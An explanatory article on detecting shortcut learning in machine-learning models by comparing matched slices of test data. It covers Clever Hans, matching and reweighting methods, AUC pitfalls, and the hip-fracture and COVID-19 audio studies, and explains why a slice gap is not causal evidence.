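# Testing a model for shortcut learning by comparing matched slices, and why the result is not causal evidence

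## What is a shortcut, and what does a comparison of slices measure?

Shortcut learning happens when a model comes to rely on a feature that goes with the right answer in its data but is not what the task is about. This is possible because a set of examples usually allows more than one way of getting the answers right. If most of the cow photographs in a training set also show grass, for example, a model can do well on them by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups a wide range of failures under this term and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In one of its cases, a classifier found pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token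 on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows why an ordinary test misses shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three give the same answers on any test set from the same source as the training set, so a high score on such a test doesn't show which rule the model follows.

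*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on an irrelevant correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes a formal definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This definition is too narrow because it excludes the stars and moons example, where shape alone determines the answer and location adds no information.

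A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but is not what the task is meant to test. *Shortcut dependence* means that the model's output would change if someone added or removed the shortcut and left everything else the same. A dataset can contain a shortcut that the model does not depend on. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Colour predicted the right answer well, since 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough training data, the network did not depend on colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they flipped the colour of a bar.

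### Clever Hans

The classic case of shortcut dependence is Hans, a horse owned by a Mr. von Osten in Berlin. In 1904 Hans answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music, mostly by tapping a hoof. Close observers were impressed, and Professor Stumpf, who had examined the horse, reported that September that he had found no tricks or aids of the traditional sort.

Pfungst wrote in *Clever Hans*, his account of the experiments that settled the matter, that observation under ordinary conditions was "quite insufficient" to decide between the explanations. The difficulty is the same as with the stars and moons. In an ordinary performance the questioner knows the answer, so a horse that can count and a horse that watches the questioner will tap the same number. More performances of the same kind would have produced more correct answers without showing which explanation was right.

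So Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them, sometimes hiding the number from everyone else present. Hans got 8% right in 49 trials where the number was hidden and 98% right in 42 trials where the questioner knew it. For example, he tapped fourteen for an eight that no person had seen, but tapped eight when von Osten knew the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the total. Hans answered 3 of 31 correctly, compared with 29 of 31 when someone knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on the horse being tired or unsettled.

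Finding the cue took longer. With large blinders on, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the failures. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had gone worse, because Hans strained to look round them and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted those trials as "not seen". By that count, Hans would have been right a little over half the time without seeing the questioner, and the visual explanation would have looked wrong. Sorting trials into the wrong group can therefore make a comparison misleading.

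The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then found that he could make Hans fail by suppressing the movement, and could get any response he liked by making it deliberately. Controlling the movement in this way is an *intervention*, meaning that the tester deliberately changes the shortcut and leaves everything else alone. Someone who only watches sees the head movements as they happen to occur, along with everything that tends to accompany them.

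### Slices and the gap

Testers of machine-learning models often start by observing rather than intervening, because they have a large set of labelled test examples that are easy to sort but laborious to change. A *slice* is a subset of test examples that share a stated property, such as all the photographs that contain a dog. *HiBug2* (2025) presents a method for finding "error slices", on which a model does badly. It describes each slice by the model's average performance and the number of examples, since results on larger slices are more likely to hold for new data. An error slice need not involve a shortcut, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of melanoma on darker skin.

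To test for a suspected shortcut, a tester compares the model's performance on two slices, one with the shortcut and one without it. The slices are usually chosen to be alike in other recorded properties, so they are called *matched slices*. The *gap* is the model's performance on the slice with the shortcut minus its performance on the slice without it.

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) introduced SPIRE, a method for finding and repairing shortcuts in image classifiers. They trained a classifier on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and measured how well it detected tennis rackets. It was right on 86.6% of photographs showing a racket and a person, but on only 41.2% of those showing a racket and no person. This gap of 45.4 percentage points suggests that the model uses people to detect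 rackets. Doing so could have helped it in training, because 99% of the racket images in COCO contain a person, compared with 54% of images overall.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which images go into the slices. Among photographs with no racket, the model was only 0.5 points less accurate when a person was present. Plumb and colleagues point out that even this small gap matters, because photographs with people and no racket accounted for roughly 40% of the model's errors on COCO's own mix of images.

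Photographs of a racket with a person probably differ from photographs of a racket alone in many ways besides the person. A racket with a person is likely to be in someone's hand, outdoors on a court, with a ball nearby. A racket alone may be lying under a chair or sticking out of a bag, half hidden and at an odd angle. A model that doesn't rely on people to detect rackets could still do worse on the images without people, simply because the rackets in them are harder to see. The two sets of images may also come from different sources. Rackets appear in about 3% of COCO images, and only one in a hundred of those lacks a person, which leaves roughly three images in ten thousand. Where a slice was too small, Plumb and colleagues added photographs from Google Images to bring it to at least 30.

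A property that differs between the slices and itself affects the model's performance is a *confounder*, though some of the literature uses that word for the shortcut itself. Plumb and colleagues concede in an appendix that natural images from two groups will probably differ in further ways, and they did not rely on the gap to identify the shortcut. They covered the people with grey boxes, leaving the racket visible, and found that the model's prediction changed 63% of the time. Masking one object to test the detection of another changed predictions only about 10% of the time on average, so the grey boxes alone are an unlikely explanation. This test, rather than the gap, shows that the model relied on the people, as the gap had led them to suspect. Unlike the 45.4-point gap, the 63% counts predictions that changed in either direction.

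### Two formulas that look alike

Let *S* be 1 when an example contains the shortcut and 0 when it does not. Let *M* be the model's score on the example, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that the average of *M* over a slice is the accuracy on that slice. Then

gap = E[*M* | *S* = 1] − E[*M* | *S* = 0]

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among examples where". For the rackets this is 0.866 − 0.412 = 0.454.

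Shortcut dependence calls for something else. Write *M*(1) for the model's score on an example with the shortcut present, and *M*(0) for its score on the same example with the shortcut absent. Then

effect = E[*M*(1) − *M*(0)].

The gap compares some examples with other examples. The effect compares each example with itself. An invented test set of four racket photographs shows how far apart the two can be:

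| Photograph | Person present? | *M*(1) | *M*(0) | Score on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally at the net | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Serve | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Racket in a cupboard | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Racket under a bed | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right on both photographs with people and wrong on both without, so the gap is 100 points. But the presence of a person changes whether the model is right in only one of the four photographs, so the effect is 25 points. The other 75 points are bias, which arises because the model gets the cupboard and the bed wrong whether or not anyone is standing there.

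A tester who sorts the photographs sees only the last column. The rally photograph has a player in it, so running the model on it yields *M*(1). Its *M*(0) is the score on a photograph that does not exist, with the same racket, light and court but no player. The cupboard photograph yields *M*(0), and its *M*(1) is missing. Each example supplies only one of the two scores, but calculating the effect requires both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a child who can spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, but not on both. Holland calls the gap defined above the "prima facie causal effect" and shows that in general it does not equal the average causal effect. The two are equal when chance alone decides which units receive the treatment, but nobody chose at random which rackets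 would appear with a player.

A trained model is easier to test than a schoolchild in one respect. Holland contrasts the child with a light switch, which anyone can try in both positions, provided that the bulb behaves the same from one minute to the next and the first trial doesn't affect the second. A model with fixed weights comes close to meeting those conditions, apart from any randomness in how it generates its output, so the tester can run it twice. But the tester still lacks a second photograph that differs from the first only in the suspected shortcut, and somebody has to intervene to make one.

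Goyal and colleagues define the effect this way, as the difference between a classifier's average output when the experimenter sets a concept to present and its average output when the experimenter sets it to absent. They could calculate it exactly for the coloured bars because they controlled how each image was generated. For natural photographs, they had to train a second model to produce the altered versions, and they warn that this model may learn the correlation at issue, for example by adding cars when asked to add bicycles.

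### What "the model uses the shortcut" can mean

People who ask whether a model uses a shortcut may mean any of three things, and the answer can be different for each, even for the same model.

Someone testing a model may want to know whether its output responds to the shortcut, which is shortcut dependence as defined above. The grey boxes test for this directly. Correlations in the training data are a poor guide to it. Plumb and colleagues built training sets for 13 pairs of objects and strengthened the correlation within each pair until it was nearly perfect. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the models lost little or no accuracy on test images in which the two objects were independent. Conversely, people and toothbrushes are almost uncorrelated in COCO, yet hiding the people changed at least 40% of the toothbrush predictions.

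Or they may want to know whether the model's measured accuracy comes from the shortcut. A model can sometimes respond to a cue but still get most of its score from the intended feature. The more informative experiment here is often the reverse of the grey boxes, which means removing what the task is about, leaving the shortcut in place, and measuring how much of the score remains. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with benchmarks that ask questions about images. With the images removed, four leading models of the time kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark and never given the X-rays, beat every leading multimodal model on the held-out test and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

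That result is damaging for the benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about what a model does when it has the image, since the model might also be able to answer the same questions correctly from the image. The wording of the prompt matters too, as accuracy fell when Asadi and colleagues told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess. How well a model scores without images also depends on the benchmark. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, with the prompt and grading unchanged. The model passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts without the images and videos.

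A model can rely heavily on a shortcut and still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that relied on cues such as the background and performed badly where those cues were misleading. The networks had still learned the intended features well enough, but the final layer gave the shortcut too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small dataset in which the correlation did not hold, matched or beat the best existing methods.

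A network trained on data with a shortcut may still lose some of the intended feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained image networks on clean data and on data with a planted shortcut, then split the rise in error into two parts, one for taking up the shortcut and one for losing the intended feature. To measure the loss, they took the feature-extracting layers trained on the shortcut data, retrained the classifier on top of them with clean data, and compared its error with that of a network trained only on clean data. The early layers mostly took up the shortcut, while the deeper layers mostly lost the intended feature. This is consistent with Kirichenko's claim that enough of the intended feature survives to be useful.

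In research that looks inside the network, "probe" often means a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to find out what information they hold. In slice testing, a probe is a behavioural test in which the tester gives the model examples and scores its answers. A behavioural gap cannot separate a racket detector that never learned what a racket looks like from one that learned it but gives the player too much weight. Both could score 86.6% and 41.2%. The detector that already learned what a racket looks like might need only a new final layer, while the other would still need to learn it.

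## How is a matched-slice comparison built?

Matching means choosing examples to keep confounders from contributing to the gap. For the racket detector, the tester picks photographs so that the rackets in the two slices are similar in size, visibility and position. Statisticians have worked on the same problem since the 1940s, because researchers often have to compare treated and untreated people without having decided who got the treatment. Their methods can be applied to slices, with the shortcut as the treatment and the model's score as the outcome.

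Stuart (2010) reviews matching methods in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* and divides a study into two stages. In the design stage, the researcher chooses the examples to compare without using the outcomes. The analysis begins only after that choice is made. Keeping the stages separate matters even more when testing a model, because a tester can rerun a comparison in minutes and could keep changing the slices until a gap appears. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, guarded against this by writing an analysis plan in advance that included the design of their test sets.

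### Naming and labelling the shortcut

The tester must first define the shortcut exactly, because "a person anywhere in the photograph" and "a person holding the racket" give different slices.

Then every test example needs a label for the shortcut. COCO's object outlines already record which photographs contain a person, but most datasets have nothing similar. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, needed to know which chest X-rays showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Two data science students labelled the images separately, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and discarded any they still couldn't agree on.

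A classifier can do this labelling more cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found that three of the five images they inspected were automatically labelled "no drain" but contained one. If a random fraction *r* of the labels in each slice is wrong, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*r*. A gap of 20 points would appear as 16 if one label in ten were wrong. One remedy, described in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), is to keep only the images that the labelling classifier scores very high or very low. This probably makes the labels more accurate, but it leaves a test set in which the drains are unusually easy to see.

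Identifying some shortcuts takes human judgement. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict the outcomes of UK Employment Tribunal claims from summaries of the facts. The summaries come from judgments written after the decision, so their wording can reveal the result. Human experts read 1,128 test claims, and Watson and colleagues counted a claim as leaky if at least one of two annotators marked it, which gave 289 leaky claims. They call the difference in performance between leaky and clean claims the "leakage gap". They did not match the two groups, so the gap could partly reflect leaky claims being more clear-cut. As a further test, they removed the suspect phrases.

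### Choosing what to match on

The next step is to list the other properties that could affect the model's score. For the rackets, these might include the racket's size in the frame, how much of it is hidden, whether the scene is indoors, and whether the photograph came from COCO or Google Images. Stuart advises a long list, because leaving out an important confounder can cause serious bias, while including a property that turns out not to affect performance reduces precision only slightly. If the test set is small, properties that affect performance should take priority.

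The list of properties to match on should not include anything the shortcut affects. For example, if a person in the photograph raises the detector's confidence, matching photographs on that confidence would remove part of what the tester wants to measure.

Difficulty is an obvious confounder for text questions, but datasets seldom record it. *Gaperon* (2025) compares questions from the knowledge test MMLU that leaked into the training data of the model OLMo-2 with questions that didn't. Leakage takes the place of the shortcut in this comparison. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model, scored higher on the leaked questions than on the others, by 10.9 points in science and 14.2 points in the humanities. The slices were unmatched, and the researchers warn that the difficulty of the leaked questions could explain the gaps.

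*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) estimates a question's difficulty from the share of other models that answer it correctly. Leaving out the model under test keeps its answers from affecting which group a question falls into. The estimate is coarse, since the correlation between any two models' right and wrong answers was only 0.40 to 0.52. This method could also hide a shortcut that the other models share, because questions containing the shortcut would look easy. The researchers avoided this by measuring difficulty on prompts without the cue they were studying.

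### Four ways to match

Suppose that a test set holds 500 photographs of rackets, with these invented counts and accuracies:

| | With a person | Without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 380 photographs, 90% right | 20 photographs, 80% right |
| Indoors | 40 photographs, 50% right | 60 photographs, 40% right |

Overall, the detector is right on 86.2% of the photographs with a person and 50% of those without, a gap of 36.2 points. The gap is 10 points among outdoor photographs and also among indoor ones. The other 26.2 points arise because the photographs with people were mostly taken outdoors, where the detector does better whether or not a person is present.

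*Exact matching* pairs each example with one that has the same recorded properties. Here it could produce 20 outdoor pairs and 40 indoor pairs, and the gap across those pairs would be 10 points. The method is easy to understand, but fewer examples have a match as more properties are added. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that started with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that matched on six properties. Broader categories, such as ten-year age bands, give more pairs, but the tester must assume that differences within a category don't matter.

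*Nearest-neighbour matching* pairs each example in one slice with the most similar example available in the other. The tester needs a measure of distance that combines all the properties, and has to assume that examples close together on that measure are about equally hard for the model. Since the nearest example may still be far away, testers often set a maximum distance, called a caliper. They must also decide whether to reuse examples, which gives closer matches but can let a few examples dominate the result.

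*Propensity scores* reduce the whole list to one number, the probability that an example with properties *x* contains the shortcut:

e(*x*) = P(*S* = 1 | *X* = *x*).

An example's propensity score is the probability that it belongs to a particular one of the two slices, given its recorded properties. In the table, the score is 380/400 = 0.95 outdoors and 40/100 = 0.4 indoors. With a longer list of properties, the tester has to estimate it, usually by logistic regression. Among examples with the same score, the recorded properties have the same distribution in both slices. Matching on the score, a method Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced in 1983, therefore makes the slices alike as groups, though the two members of a pair can look quite different. The estimated scores must be good enough to balance the slices, which the tester can check after matching.

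*Reweighting* keeps every example but counts some more heavily than others. One common scheme gives a weight of 1/e(*x*) to examples with the shortcut and 1/(1 − e(*x*)) to those without. The reweighted accuracies in the table are 82% and 72%, so the gap is again 10 points. But each outdoor photograph without a person has a weight of 20, so a change in the detector's answer on one of them would move that slice's accuracy by 4 points. Reweighting therefore depends on accurate propensity scores more than pairing does, especially when some scores are close to 0 or 1.

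Pairing and weighting give the same result here only because the gap is the same outdoors and indoors. If the gap were 30 points outdoors and 5 indoors, pairing would give about 13 points and weighting 25, because a third of the pairs are outdoors, compared with four fifths of the reweighted photographs. Both results are correct, but for different mixtures of photographs, so anyone reporting a matched gap should state which mixture it covers.

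Whichever method the tester uses, the matched gap is an average of the gaps within groups of similar examples:

matched gap = Σ *w*(*x*) × (E[*M* | *S* = 1, *X* = *x*] − E[*M* | *S* = 0, *X* = *x*])

where *w*(*x*) is the weight of the group with properties *x*. If the weights are the groups' shares of the whole test set, this equals the effect under two conditions. Within each group, the presence of the shortcut must be unrelated to *M*(1) and *M*(0), the scores that the examples would get with and without it. Each group must also contain examples of both kinds, so that e(*x*) is never 0 or 1. The tester can check the second condition by counting. No check on the recorded data can confirm the first, because it also concerns properties that nobody recorded.

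Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, used reweighting to compare a model's performance across groups. They reweighted the whole population to match one group's mix of recorded properties, then measured how much of the difference in performance remained. On US census data, the recorded properties explained more of the difference between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. They warn that the method can mislead when the model fits the data badly. If a model does poorly on some kind of case and one group has more of those cases, reweighting can remove the difference even when better training would have fixed the problem.

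### Examples with no counterpart

Some examples have no comparable examples in the other slice. If every photograph of a professional match shows a player, reweighting can't show how the detector would do on photographs of professional matches without a player.

Researchers usually drop these examples, so the gap describes only the ones that remain. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead reweights two groups towards a shared distribution, giving the most weight to the kinds of example that are common in both. This also limits the result to where the groups overlap.

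Sometimes few items in the two groups can be matched. *Know2Guess* (2026) compares questions that a model is likely to have seen in training with questions it is unlikely to have seen. Exact matching on three properties left ten questions in each group. The researchers regard this result as a finding about their benchmark as much as an estimate, because it shows how closely the risk of earlier exposure correlates with question type. They also repeated the comparison with other sets of matching properties to show how much the result depends on that choice.

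*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar failure in an attempt to compare models trained before a benchmark's release with models trained after it. For most of the benchmarks, all 12 models could have seen the questions, so there was no clean model to compare against. The effect was stable only for a benchmark released in the middle of the period, when the clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

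### Checking the balance and computing the gap

After matching, the tester checks whether the slices are alike. The usual measure is the *standardised difference*, the difference between the two slices' averages on a property divided by that property's standard deviation. If rackets fill 6% of the frame on average in one slice and 4% in the other, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standardised difference is 0.4. According to Stuart, a later regression adjustment can be trusted to handle differences only up to 0.25. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) cites a stricter, widely used limit of 0.10, but also reports simulations in which well-balanced matched sets still gave misleading intervals. If the balance is poor, the tester matches again, still without looking at the model's scores.

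Significance tests are a poor way to check balance. A difference may be non-significant only because the matched slices are small, and randomly discarding examples can make balance appear to improve. Stuart therefore recommends measures that don't depend on sample size.

Only now does the tester compute the gap, along with a confidence interval. For accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₀ on independent slices of *n*₁ and *n*₀ examples, the approximate 95% interval is

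(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ ).

If accuracy is 70% on one slice and 50% on the other, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points either way with 300 examples per slice, and about 42 points with ten. The tester can also use the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the matched data, with replacement, and recomputes the gap for each one. When several examples come from the same patient or document, the tester should resample whole patients or documents, because treating related examples as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

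### Which negatives belong in an AUC?

Medical studies often report an AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC for a slice therefore depends on the negatives as well as the positives. Take an invented model that adds 30 points to the score of anything containing the shortcut:

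| | With the shortcut | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of positives | 90, 70 | 60, 40 |
| Scores of negatives | 80, 50 | 50, 20 |

If each slice keeps its own negatives, the model ranks three of the four pairs correctly in each slice, so both AUCs are 0.75 and the gap is zero, even though the shortcut raises every score. If both slices use the negatives without the shortcut, the AUC is 1 for the slice with the shortcut and 0.75 for the slice without it. If both use the negatives with the shortcut, the AUCs are 0.75 and 0.25. The gap for the same model is therefore 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the choice of negatives.

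*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by reporting several AUCs for classifiers that detect toxic comments and may wrongly associate words such as "gay" with toxicity. One AUC uses only comments that mention a given identity. Another compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that don't, and it falls when the mention alone makes harmless comments score higher than toxic ones. In the invented example, these two AUCs are 0.75 and 0.25.

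In studies of chest drains, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used the same 300 drain-free negatives for both slices, while Pedersen and colleagues also divided the negatives by whether they showed a drain, so the gaps from the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Rebalancing the test set

A tester can also measure how much of the model's performance remains when the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. The tester resamples the test set until the shortcut is equally common among positives and negatives, then compares the model's performance before and after. This rebalancing matches positives to negatives on the suspected shortcuts, whereas a slice comparison matches examples with and without the shortcut on everything else that matters.

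Several studies use this design. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests models on original, balanced and inverted test sets. The inverted set reverses the correlation found in training. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does the same for text, but uses "matched" to mean the test set that agrees with the training data. Methods without shortcut removal did best on that set, as expected, because the shortcut still helps there.

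For accuracy, there is a simple relation between the two designs. Call an example *aligned* if the shortcut points to the right answer and *conflicting* if it points to a wrong one. If a share *q* of the original test set is aligned, and the model's accuracy is *a* on aligned examples and *c* on conflicting ones, then

accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*.

Suppose a share *q* of the test examples are aligned with the shortcut, and the model's accuracy is *a* on those and *c* on the conflicting ones. Changing *q* to one half lowers the overall accuracy by (*q* − ½)(*a* − *c*), provided that the mix of examples within each group stays the same. A model that uses only the shortcut would score 90% when *q* is 0.9, 50% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.1. But rebalancing does not remove other differences between the two groups. Conflicting examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the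 shortcut, and then accuracy would fall even if the model ignored it.

### The hip-fracture study

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, applied this design to a model that detects fractures in X-rays. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients in the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, and 3% of the radiographs showed a fracture. They trained the model on 17,587 images and tested it on 5,970. Its AUC on the full test set was 0.78.

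Models trained on the same image features could also identify the scanner almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and could often tell whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). A model given only hospital variables like these, without any image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not raise the AUC.

To test whether the image model exploited these associations, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and changed which images without fractures they included. They used Gower's dissimilarity, which can combine numbers and categories, to measure how much each image without a fracture differed from each fracture image. In its standard form, it divides the difference between two cases on a numerical variable by the variable's range, scores a category as 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't, and averages the results. For each fracture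 image in turn, they then picked the closest image without a fracture that they had not already used.

They did this with three lists of variables. The shortest had only age and sex. The second covered all the patient variables by adding body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The longest also included hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. As a placebo, they made another test set of randomly picked images. In the preprint of the paper, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) also reported the model's sensitivity (the share of fractures it detected) and specificity (the share of images without fractures that it correctly classified).

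| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (full test set) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| At random | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The random test set rules out the smaller size as the cause of the decline. Matching on age and sex also barely changed the AUC, so matching on those variables alone would have missed the problem. After matching on the full list of variables, the AUC was 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than guessing. Sensitivity hardly changed because every test set contained the same fractures. The model failed on the new negatives, wrongly flagging 63% of those in the last test set.

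Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the patient and hospital variables were the main source of the model's predictions, and that it detected fractures indirectly through them. The results show that this model could not pick out fractures among patients who were similar on the recorded variables. The causal conclusion also requires that the model can pick up these variables from the image, and that the matched negatives are no harder to tell from fractures for any other reason. The scanner result makes the first very plausible. The second is less certain, because matching favours frail, elderly patients whose doctors had reason to suspect a fracture. Their hips may look more like broken ones, in which case a model that examined the bone, but not very well, would also do worse on them.

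The results don't show which variables mattered. Matching on the patients' symptoms also happened to even out the odds of fracture between the two most-used scanners, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 may be partly due to the scanner. The interval around 0.52 may also be too narrow, since the 411 images in that test set came from only 186 patients.

Badgeley and colleagues used a crude model. They shrank the radiographs to 299 by 299 pixels and gave the classifier only ten summary features of each image. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. With so little fine detail, the classifier may have had few ways to detect a fracture except through variables correlated with one.

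Badgeley and colleagues then ran the same test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both randomly chosen and fully matched negatives. That model used much sharper images, zoomed in on the hip joint, and was trained on more fractures. But the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, and a shortcut based on an unrecorded variable could have remained after matching.

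Coppock and colleagues later used stricter matching on a larger scale to study classifiers meant to detect COVID-19 from recordings of voices and coughs. Of 93 earlier papers on the idea, 44 had reported an AUC or a similar score above 0.90. Coppock and colleagues gathered recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, and their classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set. But most participants had taken a test because they had symptoms, so the classifier could do well by detecting that someone was ill. This shortcut is partly a real consequence of the disease. It still counts as a shortcut because the aim was to find a sign of infection that people can't report themselves, and they can report a cough.

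For the matched test set, the researchers required an exact match on recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and the answers to six yes-or-no questions about symptoms and asthma. This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, and the AUC fell to 0.619. They also retrained the classifier on matched data, so that it could no longer learn from those variables. If the original classifier had relied on symptoms and missed a strong sign of infection, retraining should have raised the AUC considerably, but it rose only to 0.635.

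Coppock and colleagues then tested whether the remaining performance came from infection. They took a simpler classifier with an AUC of 0.60 and replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. The AUC fell only to 0.55, even though none of the recordings now came from an infected person. They therefore suspect that unmeasured differences, such as the room or an unreported symptom, account for some of the remaining performance, but they do not consider the evidence conclusive.

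## How large must a gap be before a model is flagged?

A *flag* is a decision that a gap is large enough to call for further testing. There is no standard size, but most written rules use some combination of a minimum gap, a significance test, a minimum slice size and a correction for testing many slices. None of these works well alone. With 20,000 examples in each slice, a difference between 80% and 79% accuracy is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though it would rarely matter. With ten examples in each slice, a model that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of example will show a gap of 20 points or more in about four comparisons out of ten.

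Rules for flagging a model use different criteria. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a tool for finding slices on which a model does badly, takes a minimum slice size and a p-value threshold as inputs. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model really did equally well on both slices. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group of patients with everyone else and counts a difference as significant if its corrected p-value is below 0.05, whether or not the difference is large enough to matter.

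### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduces Slice Finder, a tool that searches a dataset for slices on which a model does badly. To choose them, it combines a minimum effect size, a significance test and a limit on false discoveries. It compares each slice with all the remaining examples, without matching. It measures performance by the model's loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get further from the right answers.

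A slice has to pass two tests. Its effect size must reach a minimum that the user chooses:

φ = √2 × (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)

where *L*₁ and *L*₀ are the average losses inside and outside the slice, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. Chung and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and they set the minimum at 0.4 in several experiments. If the loss were simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, 80% accuracy against 62% would give an effect size of 0.4. A drop from 80% to 75% would give only 0.12, so this minimum would ignore it.

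The difference must also be significant by Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and variability:

*t* = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / √(σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₀²/*n*₀)

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of examples. More data makes *t* larger but leaves the effect size roughly where it was.

Some of Slice Finder's output shows why a rule needs to test both effect size and significance. In most of their experiments, Chung and colleagues assumed for simplicity that every slice was significant and filtered only by effect size. One of their models used census data on about 30,000 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. The tool returned two slices with an effect size of 0.58, one of 14,065 married people and one of seven people. If losses vary as much inside these slices as outside, *t* is about 50 for the married people and 1.5 for the seven. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires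 a *t* of about 1.94 for a slice that small, so the seven-person slice would fail.

### Testing many slices

At the 5% level, a test wrongly flags about one in twenty slices where there is no real difference. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests give a 34% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95⁸, if the tests are independent). An automated search can run thousands of tests.

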